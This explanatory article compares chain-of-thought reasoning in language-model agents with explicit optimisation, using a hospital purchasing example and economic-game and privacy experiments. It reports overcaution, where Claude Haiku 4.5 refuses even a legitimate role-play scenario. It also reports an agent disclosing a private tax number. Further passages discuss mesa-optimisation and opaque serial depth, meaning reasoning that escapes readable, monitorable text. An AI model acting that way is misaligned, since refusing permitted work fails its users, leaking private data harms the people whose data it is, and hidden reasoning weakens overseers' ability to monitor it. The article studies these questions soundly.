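# Deciding by chained natural-language reasoning versus explicit optimisation

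## Deciding in words and deciding by maximising

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model a description of its situation and carries out the action the model writes. Before the action, the model usually writes notes on what is going on, what its job is, what it might do and what would follow. In the standard theory of rational choice, the decision-maker instead lists the options, gives each a number and takes the option with the highest one.

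Researchers disagree about how deciding by reasoning in words relates to explicit optimisation. The reasoning may be a search for the best option, carried out in ordinary sentences, or it may be a different way of choosing, closer to how an experienced clerk acts on a sense of what the job calls for. The answer affects whether anyone can predict an agent that reasons in words, what an overseer gains by reading its text, and how firmly the agent keeps to a goal.

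### From the next word to an action

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that developers train the network by lowering its average surprise on human writing. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is small if that probability was one half and much larger if it was one hundredth. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole text.

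A program around the network generates text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Drawing "reliable" instead of "cheap" early on changes the probabilities for everything that follows.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer or action. Researchers first produced it by prompting. As *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) recounts, they showed a model a few worked examples, and the model then wrote out its own steps and did better at mathematics and logic. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to make models write a long chain of thought before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. The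 rewards usually come from domains such as mathematics and code, where, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) points out, a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a correct answer does not directly train the model to write steps that accurately record how it reached that answer.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) describe a compact loop that is enough to turn text into action, which they also propose as a model of how people decide. The agent receives an observation in words. It then builds up a series of short passages, some fetched from memory and some sampled from the model, each depending on the observation and all earlier passages. The final passage is the action. The agent saves the whole record in memory, the world changes, and a new observation arrives. The passages can include a numerical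 score for how good an option is, but the loop doesn't require one.

### Two suppliers

Explicit optimisation has three parts: a set of candidates, an objective that gives each candidate a score, and a rule that selects the candidate with the best score. A program that scores several options but then picks the most familiar one does not optimise in this sense.

When the results of an act are uncertain, the usual objective is expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome one number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the notation of Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, slightly simplified, it is

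EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

where a is the act, the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, p(s) is the probability of a state, and u(a, s) is the utility of what the act brings about in that state.

Suppose a hospital runs a purchasing agent that has to order surgical gloves from one of two suppliers. Supplier A delivers on time in 95% of cases and costs 60. Supplier B delivers on time in 80% of cases and costs 40. Let an on-time delivery be worth 100 and a late one nothing, in the same units as the costs. An order from A has a utility of 40 if it arrives on time and −60 if it is late, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (−60) = 35. The expected utility of an order from B is 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × (−40) = 40, so a maximiser orders from B.

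The agent can also reach its decision by answering a series of questions, which Leibo and colleagues call a decision logic. It first asks what kind of situation this is, and answers that a hospital is restocking something its operating theatres use every day. It then asks what its role is, and answers that it is the buyer who has to keep the theatres running. Finally, it asks what such a buyer does, and answers that they choose the supplier that delivers. The agent therefore orders from A without multiplying anything.

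An agent that orders from A may still be maximising. If an on-time delivery is worth v, A is better than B whenever 0.95v − 60 is greater than 0.80v − 40, which is true when v is above about 133.

| Worth of an on-time delivery | Score of A | Score of B | A maximiser orders from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 40 | B |
| 133.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |
| 200 | 130 | 120 | A |

A v of 200 is not excessive for a hospital that cancels operations when the gloves run out. Buyers with v at 100 and v at 200 rank the four possible outcomes in the same order: cheap and on time, expensive and on time, cheap and late, expensive and late. They differ only in how much they prefer one outcome to another, and that is enough to reverse their decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with the example of a walker deciding whether to take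 an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. The walker most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

A change in the agent's beliefs can alter its choice just as a change in its values can. If an on-time delivery is still worth 100, but the agent suspects that B's record overstates its reliability and that the true rate is below 75%, A is again the better choice. An observer who sees one order for A therefore cannot tell whether the agent is a maximiser that values punctuality highly, a maximiser that distrusts B, or an agent that asked what a good hospital buyer does. This is an instance of a general result that Levine reports, that without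 further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. An order for B would be no more conclusive, since an agent that asked what a thrifty public hospital does could easily choose B too. A long series of orders at varying prices would be more informative, at least about whether any single utility function fits them all.

### Two meanings of "optimiser"

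Some of the disagreement about language-model agents is about what "optimiser" means. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its mechanism rather than its results. A system counts if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The paper's example of something that doesn't count is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search. Its designer did the searching before the cap was made.

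Economists more often use "optimiser" to mean anything that acts as if it maximised something. The classical support for this usage is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. It assumes four conditions: the chooser can compare any two lotteries; the preferences never run in a circle; small changes in the odds cause no abrupt reversals; and mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference unchanged. Any chooser who meets all four ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function. The theorem places no condition on how the chooser arrives at these preferences, so a table of memorised answers would qualify if its answers met the four conditions.

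Without further conditions, the behavioural meaning applies to every system. Hubinger and colleagues call whatever a system appears to optimise its "behavioral objective", and note that even a brick has one, since one can always write down an objective that awards 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. Calling an agent an optimiser in this sense is informative only when the objective is much simpler than a list of the agent's actions and predicts actions not yet observed.

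Decision theorists have long recognised this split. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Thoma distinguishes using expected utility to guide a decision from using it to judge one afterwards, which is close to the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between procedural and substantive rationality. If most people calculate badly and do better with rules of thumb, one can hold that expected utility is the right standard for judging choices but a poor method for making them. Likewise, the hospital's auditors could correctly approve the order from A as the best one at a value of 200, even though the agent never used that number.

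Evidence for one meaning is weak evidence for the other, so it helps to look at both what an agent does and what goes on inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a goal square. It compares the agent's moves with the best possible ones and uses probes, small programs trained to read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, with rough cues to the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with it. After the model had written out its reasoning, its internal activity held less information about the layout and more about the next move. These results don't show that the agent runs a search, because it could use a map and a goal with a rule as simple as "step towards the goal".

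### Where the optimising could happen

If the hospital agent involves any real search against a real objective, that search could happen during the model's training, inside a single pass through the network, in the text the model writes, or in a program that surrounds the model. An agent may involve search in several of these places, or only in training.

Training certainly involves optimisation. It searches for parameter settings that score well, so the model is a product of optimisation whatever it does later. A model may favour dependable suppliers because that tendency scored well in training, without working out that they are the better choice. The training objective also does not simply become the agent's own. Levine warns that a model trained to maximise a reward often does not seek that reward once in use.

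Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would produce a network that also searches for itself. Let P be the total amount of optimisation that training can apply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the range of possibilities. Let N be the number of different kinds of task, each needing its own policy. Let x be the optimisation that the finished network does on each task as it meets it, and f(x) what training must spend to produce a network able to do that much. The optimisation that reaches each task is then

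(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose every bit of x uses up 10 bits of training. With 5 kinds of task, each bit of x removes 2 bits of ready-made skill per task and gives back 1, so it is better to build in habits. With 100 kinds of task, it removes only a tenth of a bit per task and gives back 1, so a network that searches does better. Language models meet a very wide variety of tasks, which on this argument favours search. However, this argument depends on the assumption that tasks share nothing, and human language contains many things that tasks share.

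A single pass through the network may not have room for a search, because the network has a fixed number of layers and can therefore take only a fixed number of steps. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that we should therefore expect a messy stack of heuristics rather than a clean search procedure. It compares the network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates very little in that second and relies on instincts built through years of careful calculation. Such instincts can be very effective. Without its search procedure, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero still played very well, though not as well as the best human players.

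Something like planning does still occur within a pass. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning implicit when the plan is held in the network's hidden activity and explicit when it is part of the output. To look for implicit planning, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave five Qwen-3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got such cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features in the networks, patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, that stood for the later word. Switching these features off made correct models worse at choosing "an", and turning them up fivefold made failing models better at it.

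That is causal evidence of a target shaping the text before it, though only one word ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen tested rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but showed little sign of building the line to suit the rhyme. The AI company Anthropic did find this in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where possible rhyme words were active in advance and the model then wrote a line leading up to one of them. Several words active at once look more like a set of candidates than the single word "accountant" does. Neither study shows a network scoring rival plans for something like a purchase. But both used models that are small or old by current standards, and Levine notes that newer ones are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

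Writing out its reasoning lets a model take more steps than a single pass allows, because each token goes back into the input and later passes can build on what earlier ones worked out. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that optimisation would be easier for a system that could save and recall intermediate results, and a chain of thought makes this possible. A model can list both suppliers, work out 35 and 40, and order from B. That would be explicit optimisation by any definition, with every part written out. When a model generates and compares candidates more loosely, in its text or in its internal activity and without a separate search program, the process is usually called implicit search.

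Finally, a program around the model can do the optimising. Hubinger and colleagues describe the strongest chess and Go programs of 2019 as working this way. A hand-written procedure explored sequences of moves, and a trained network estimated which were promising. Similarly, the hospital could have the model draft ten purchasing plans, then use a separate program to score each with a formula and keep the top one. The whole system would then be an optimiser even if the model only wrote what a buyer typically writes. Its objective would also be in a line of code that an administrator could read and change, which isn't possible when the objective is encoded in a network's weights.

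### Four views

There are four main views of what the hospital agent does when it reasons in writing before placing an order. Leibo and colleagues hold that it completes a familiar pattern by doing what such a buyer does in such a situation, and that it maximises nothing. A second view is that the written reasoning is itself a search, in which the suppliers are the candidates and the remarks about them are rough scores. A third is that the choice of A is already fixed in the network before the reasoning starts, and the words only justify it. The fourth is that the agent satisfices, taking the first option that looks good enough without checking whether B is better.

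## The view that a question chain completes a pattern and maximises nothing

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen proposed that people generally act as though they had answered three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? They called this the logic of appropriateness. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road probably does so because that is what drivers do at red lights, not because they have weighed the fine against the minute lost.

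Leibo and colleagues build this idea into a theory of how people decide, in which a language model stands in for everything a person has absorbed from their culture. The assumption that people have something like a language model in their heads is speculative, but the hospital's purchasing agent does run on one.

### From an observation to an action

Leibo and colleagues also give their loop from observation to action as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the model produces each new piece of text z(k), such as a thought or a plan, from the observation o and all the earlier pieces:

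z(k) ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z(1), …, z(k−1)) )

Here p is the language model, ~ means "drawn at random according to", and φₖ is a template that turns the text so far into a prompt, for instance by adding the question "What kind of situation is this?" The agent can also add a piece from memory by turning the text so far into a query and retrieving the stored memory that matches it most closely. The action is one last draw from p, given all the text so far.

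The question chain doesn't assign a number to the value of an outcome. Its retrieval step does perform a small explicit optimisation, since it scores the memories and picks the highest. But the score measures how closely a memory resembles the query, regardless of whether using that memory does good or harm. "Maximises nothing" therefore means that no step in the loop has to maximise value.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the loop with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her memory supplies that she is hungry and likes to eat apples. Asked what Alice does next, the model will probably continue the text with her eating the apple. If her memory also holds a request from her friend Bob to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably deter her more strongly than Bob's request, and would also come up on many other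 occasions. If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, she needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the model has already learned that. If the agent first asks how long it is until Alice's next meal, and the answer is that there is a feast in an hour, she may well eat nothing.

A utility theorist can account for each of these choices by adding a term for Bob's goodwill, a penalty for breaking a rule and a value for arriving hungry at a feast. But the theorist must first notice that each term matters and then add it by hand. The language model needs only the sentence about Bob, because it has learned from human writing what usually follows from a friend's request. This is the view's most attractive feature, although the example is a thought experiment and the continuations are the ones Leibo and colleagues expect from the model.

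### Two decision logics

Leibo and colleagues describe two sequences of questions an agent might work through: logic A, which economists attribute to a rational chooser, and logic B, which comes from March and Olsen.

| | Logic A: rationality | Logic B: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| First question | What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| Second question | What would follow from each? | What kind of person am I? |
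| Third question | Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? |

The same model answers both sets of questions by continuing text. Leibo and colleagues don't dispute that an agent that worked through logic A accurately would be optimising explicitly, but they deny that it must have an underlying drive to maximise. On their account, people learn logic A much as they learn table manners, through instruction and other people's approval or disapproval. In some roles, they say, people are expected to calculate. A journal rejects an economist's paper for violating the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

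In some domains, skilled people can do very well without explicit optimisation. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with these bows. The makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught. An engineer could model the bow as the solution to an optimisation problem and still be wrong about how the maker arrived at it.

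On this view, a stated goal also works by making some continuations more likely than others, as Bob's request did. Suppose a prompt states that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits and asks for the most effective action. A model trained on business writing will continue with the sort of action that business writing recommends, without scoring the options against the goal. If this is right, a purchasing agent told to minimise spending will behave roughly like people who are described as minimising spending, with the same scruples and mistakes.

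Leibo and colleagues treat preferences as a product of the reasoning process rather than an input to it. The model writes a line such as "I am the kind of person who likes rock music" in its working text by completing a pattern in its memories, and that line then influences what it chooses next. If someone later turns to electronic music, an economist who inferred one fixed utility function from their past behaviour has trouble explaining the change. Leibo and colleagues explain it by saying that the person's memories have changed, and so has the likely completion. They attribute more stable habits to norms stored in the model's parameters.

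Concordia, a library for simulating groups of people, is an early piece of software that works this way. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They took their inspiration, and the design of the agents' memory, from earlier generative agents by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. A Concordia agent consists of components, such as an identity, a plan or an account of its finances, and each component adds text to the prompt for the agent's next action. Components can also contain ordinary code, so a hunger component can count calories. After an agent acts, a "game master", named after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens. DeepMind researchers have since rewritten the library. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas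 and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a researcher can replace the part of an agent that makes the decision without changing its other components.

### The parsimony argument

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theory, which assumes a mechanism that maximises utility and needs the modeller to supply a utility function for every situation. Their theory assumes a single mechanism, pattern completion. Since pattern completion can reproduce maximising behaviour through logic A, they argue that it explains everything rational choice explains. They think it also deals more naturally with things that are awkward to explain with rational choice, such as taboos on harmless foods. They conclude that their theory should be preferred by Occam's razor.

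This may not be the right way to count. The single mechanism is a network with billions of parameters, fitted to an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the utility function for surgical gloves needed one number, the worth of an on-time delivery. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the same network works for gloves, apples and funerals, while the economist chooses a new function each time. That is reasonable, but it supports the theory's generality more than its simplicity. It also leaves out how much the researcher still supplies, including preferences written in words. Alice eats the apple because someone wrote in her memory that she likes apples.

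More seriously, the theory may not rule anything out. If logic A, logic B and every other procedure are all pattern completion, then for any choice there is some context that makes it a likely completion. Utility theory has the same problem in its loosest form, in which even a brick maximises something. For a language-model agent, the general claim is true by construction, because the program draws every action from p. It would still be true if the working text contained a flawless search through a thousand purchasing plans, so the fact that an agent completes text is no evidence that it isn't searching.

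The theory makes predictions once someone fixes the model and the context in advance. Leibo and colleagues define a test that replaces a fraction f of the agent's memories of what people did in some situation with memories of people doing something else. An agent that follows convention should become steadily more likely to do the new thing as f rises. This theory and maximisation predict different choices when precedent favours one option and the payoffs favour another. For example, one could fill the purchasing agent's memory with buyers who chose supplier B, while stating all the prices and delivery rates in full. A maximiser would have no reason to switch to B unless those precedents contained new information about the suppliers. One could also leave the precedents alone and raise A's price tenfold. An agent that kept ordering from A would then be following precedent at a cost that few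 utility functions could justify.

### After training on rewards

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) observed in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier and longer version of the theory, that the most powerful AI systems had all learned by imitating human language rather than emerging from reinforcement learning. That is no longer a safe premise, because developers now train reasoning models heavily on outcomes. Such training makes whatever text led to success more likely, whether or not a person would have written it.

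A little arithmetic shows what this does to a habit. One common form of the training also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting probabilities. The ideal result is then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose imitation has left the purchasing agent choosing A in 80% of cases and B in 20%, and that training then gives a reward of 1 for B and nothing for A. With β at 1, B's share rises to about 40%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β at 0.2 to 97%. The finished agent needn't calculate anything when it places an order. It is still completing a pattern, but rewards have had a large part in making the pattern.

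So the formalism still applies after this kind of training, but the cultural explanation gradually weakens. That explanation probably works best for behaviour that nobody rewarded directly, such as the manners of a business letter. For mathematics or software, "what does a person such as I do?" may be a poor description of what the model has learned. The formalism is also compatible with training having produced a network that searches internally.

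Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same training, that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms at all. Sarma argues that to respond to a norm, a system must treat some limits as ones it may never trade away, and must be able to stop when one is threatened because of the breach itself, without comparing expected rewards. In Sarma's example, an aircraft is in a storm with contradictory instruments, and the autopilot keeps optimising while the human pilot stops because continuing is impermissible. Sarma argues that language models fail both conditions because training on human ratings compresses accuracy, politeness and safety into one score, so each can be traded for the others. A very large penalty for crossing a limit would not help, since it would be another term in the same sum.

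The argument assumes that maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output of the system. That is a fair description of training, but a finished model usually receives no reward while it runs. The program simply draws tokens from the probabilities learned in training. Sarma anticipates part of this objection and replies that drawing an unlikely token by chance is not the same as refusing on principle. That is true, but it doesn't show that the running model is maximising anything. Optimisation can produce things that don't themselves optimise, such as a bottle cap. Whether training on a single score can produce a network that treats a limit as fixed has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be inferred from the shape of the score.

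Sarma and Leibo also mean different things by responding to a norm. Leibo and colleagues require only that seeing or remembering other people's disapproval makes an act less likely. A purchasing agent that avoids a supplier after the hospital's board criticises it would pass this test. To pass Sarma's test, the agent would have to keep avoiding the supplier however large the discount.

### The same requests under both logics

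*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) uses Concordia to run the same privacy scenarios under logic A and logic B. Two characters played by a language model exchange messages. One holds private information (a national identity number, bank account number or home address) and the other tries to get it.

Ebead and colleagues illustrate four types of scenario with a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. In the first, another shopper asks for the address during a chat about laptops. In the second, the shopper who asks works for a courier firm, but nobody is arranging a delivery. In the third, the retailer needs the address to deliver an order, but its marketing team is the one asking. In the fourth, the delivery team asks. Whoever holds the address should refuse in the first three and share it in the fourth. To compare the logics, they had Gemini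 2.5 Flash play the characters in nine scenarios of each type and ran each scenario three times.

| Type of request | Right response | Right under logic B | Right under logic A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need, no relevant role | Withhold | 27 of 27 | 23 of 27 |
| No need, relevant role elsewhere | Withhold | 25 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| Real need, wrong person | Withhold | 11 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Real need, right person | Share | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

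Most of the difference is in the second row, where it varies with the type of information held. Holders of bank details refused in 8 of 9 conversations under both logics. Holders of home addresses refused in 8 of 9 under logic B and in none under logic A.

In one such scenario, a farmer plans an irrigation system with a consultant who also does tax compliance work for farm grants. Under logic B, the farmer described a technical specialist discussing sensors in the recorded reasoning, and asked why software access should require a personal tax number. Under logic A, the farmer listed five options, including asking for clarification. The farmer then noted that delay could stall the grant, judged disclosure "the most efficient path forward", and handed over the number.

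That reasoning contains no probabilities and no estimate of the harm identity theft would do. The agent asked which option best served its goal, which it understood as getting the project and its funding moving. An expected-utility calculation that gave privacy a decent weight might well have ended in refusal. The result is therefore weak evidence about maximisers and better evidence for the claim that logic A is a script, since the model wrote what a brisk, goal-minded person might write and skipped the calculation. Ebead and colleagues caution that the two farm conversations do not establish that either logic protects privacy better. The counts are stronger evidence than two conversations, but they come from one model, and the 27 conversations are not independent trials because they are based on only nine scenarios.

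Another part of the experiment kept logic B and changed the holder's memories. With memories of being a trusting person, the holder gave the right response to the second type of request in only 3 of 27 conversations, down from 25, a bigger drop than switching to logic A caused. With memories of being sceptical, it gave the right response in 24, but it also turned away the rightful recipient in 5 of 27 conversations of the fourth type. This is what one would expect if the holder's answer to "what kind of person am I?" strongly affects its response. It also means that how well logic B protects privacy depends on the identity someone has written into it.

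Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all, even in a scenario where a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details, because it took the set-up for a social engineering attack. This appears to be the kind of halt that Sarma considers impossible. Sarma could answer that refusing was just the output that training had scored highest. But Sarma could say the same of anything a model did, so the claim has the same problem as the parsimony argument.

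### Reasoning and cooperation in economic games

If language models were maximisers restrained only by habits of politeness, more reasoning should make them more selfish in games where selfishness earns more. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found something very like that in the models of the time. In their main game, four players each choose whether to keep some money or put it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor and two units to the group as a whole. When asked directly, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. When Li and Shirado had it work through a chain of 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed in 33%.

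They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers and added the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Shared pot |
|---|---|---|
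| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

o1's selfish play earned it fewer points in the long run. Over ten rounds of the shared-pot game, groups of four o1 players earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players.

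These results are weaker evidence for a hidden maximiser than they seem. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write the steps of its own chain. In the example they give, the model was to clarify the objective, analyse the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compare the outcomes, and finally consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". These steps are logic A with the utility function already specified, so a model that works through them and then keeps its money may just be following the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasoned before choosing and faced the same payoffs, but its behaviour hardly changed.

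Results from newer models don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of cases without extended thinking and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. The models without extended thinking still wrote some visible text when they chose, so these comparisons are between less and more reasoning.

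*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that open reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave too much weight to the immediate payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more. The experiment fits both the explanation Leibo and colleagues would give, that the reminder changed which continuation was likely, and the one an economist would give, that it told a maximiser what to maximise.

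de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, come closer to separating them. Their reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. In the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners and Claude 4.6 never did. A purely selfish maximiser would defect there. One that also cared about fairness might not, so the last round can't settle the matter.

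A variant called the harmony game is a more telling test. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. An older set of models without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained that defecting was probably safer because its partner was so competitive. It is hard to think of a sensible objective for which defecting is the best move in this game. GPT-4o had given more weight to a familiar story about competitive partners than to the payoffs, as the pattern-completion view would predict.

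The newer reasoning models cooperated every time. Either they compare the payoffs or they have learned a better pattern, and we can't tell which from the score alone. These models differ from the older ones in size and training as well as in reasoning. When de Melo and colleagues reduced how much the newer models could think, those models still beat the older ones, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was already in the trained network before it wrote anything.

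## The view that written reasoning is a search

If the newer models in the harmony game compare the payoffs, they probably do it in the text they write before choosing. According to the search view, writing this text is how the model tries out possibilities, judges them and keeps one that holds up. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists chain of thought as a search method, alongside the tree search of game-playing programs and best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

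### How the parts correspond

A route planner is a simple search program. Its states are places on a map, its moves are roads, and its evaluation of a place might be the distance left to go. If a road is closed, the planner goes back to an earlier junction. In a chain of thought, a state is a partial solution and each reasoning step is a move. A remark like "this fails" is an evaluation, and "alternatively" usually marks a return to an earlier state to try another move. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) locates the decisions at paragraph breaks, where an opening word such as "wait" or "alternatively" sets the direction of the next step.

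Here is an invented chain for the hospital's purchasing agent:

| Text | Part in the search |
|---|---|
| "We need gloves every Monday and shouldn't overpay." | States the problem |
| "B charges only 40." | Moves to a first candidate, ordering from B |
| "But B is late one time in five, and then we cancel operations." | Evaluates that candidate as poor |
| "B could deliver a week early." | Moves on to a modified candidate |
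| "The storeroom has no space for a week's extra stock, so this fails." | Evaluates it as a dead end |
| "Alternatively, A charges 60 and is late one time in twenty." | Returns to the start and moves to a second candidate |
| "That costs more, but the theatres keep running. Order from A." | Evaluates it as acceptable and stops |

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning itself as a search of this kind. They find the idea in John Locke, who described the mind as bringing in intermediate ideas when it cannot see a connection directly. In their definition, a search turns an input x into a sequence of states

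s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

and halts at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the choice of each step f and the number of steps k must depend on the states along the way. The invented chain qualifies, because with more space in the storeroom it would have ended with an order from B and never mentioned A. A decision logic that always asks the same three questions and gives each a one-line answer does not qualify, even if its last question is which option has the highest expected value.

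Written reasoning doesn't match search exactly, because a language model normally can't erase what it wrote. A route planner that returns to a junction can restore exactly the state it was in before, but when the model considers A, the lines about B's late deliveries are still part of its input. This can help, since the dead end showed how much punctuality matters, but it can also make A look better than it would have alone.

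### The fixed-depth argument

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many calculations, but in parallel. Search often needs sequential steps, because the result of one attempt determines what to try next. Trying every branch at once would avoid the need for sequential steps, but the number of branches usually grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

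Suppose the purchasing agent has a list of which wholesalers sell to which, and must find out whether gloves from a certain factory can reach the hospital. It can write down the factory's customers, then their customers, and so on, until the hospital turns up or no new names appear. How much it has to write depends on the list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how an idealised transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of length n.

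| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits of fixed depth, which exclude the wholesaler problem |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, and still not the wholesaler problem |
| Proportional to n | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once |
| Proportional to n² | Also the wholesaler problem |
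| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can.

These theorems concern whether suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The negative results also depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory, which can fail. In October 2026, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The fixed-depth argument relies on different conjectures, under which certain step-by-step problems have no very shallow circuits.

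Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply the argument to planning. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one pass. They measure this limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of simple operations that a system can perform without going through something a person can read, such as a written token. They calculate that it is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they examined and at most 11,662 for the largest.

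Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define a version of this measure. Their group, Redwood Research, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and length is the number of tokens in the input. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length adds only 60. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, up to 10,000 passes can build on one another, which allows roughly 52 million operations in sequence.

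The argument is weak for easy decisions. A few thousand sequential operations may be enough to compare two suppliers, so the agent could choose supplier A in a single pass and write its reasons afterwards. A long text also does not prove that a model searched, since the text could make no progress towards an answer. But the argument implies that when an agent solves problems that need a very long search, some of that search happens in its text or in something that serves the same function.

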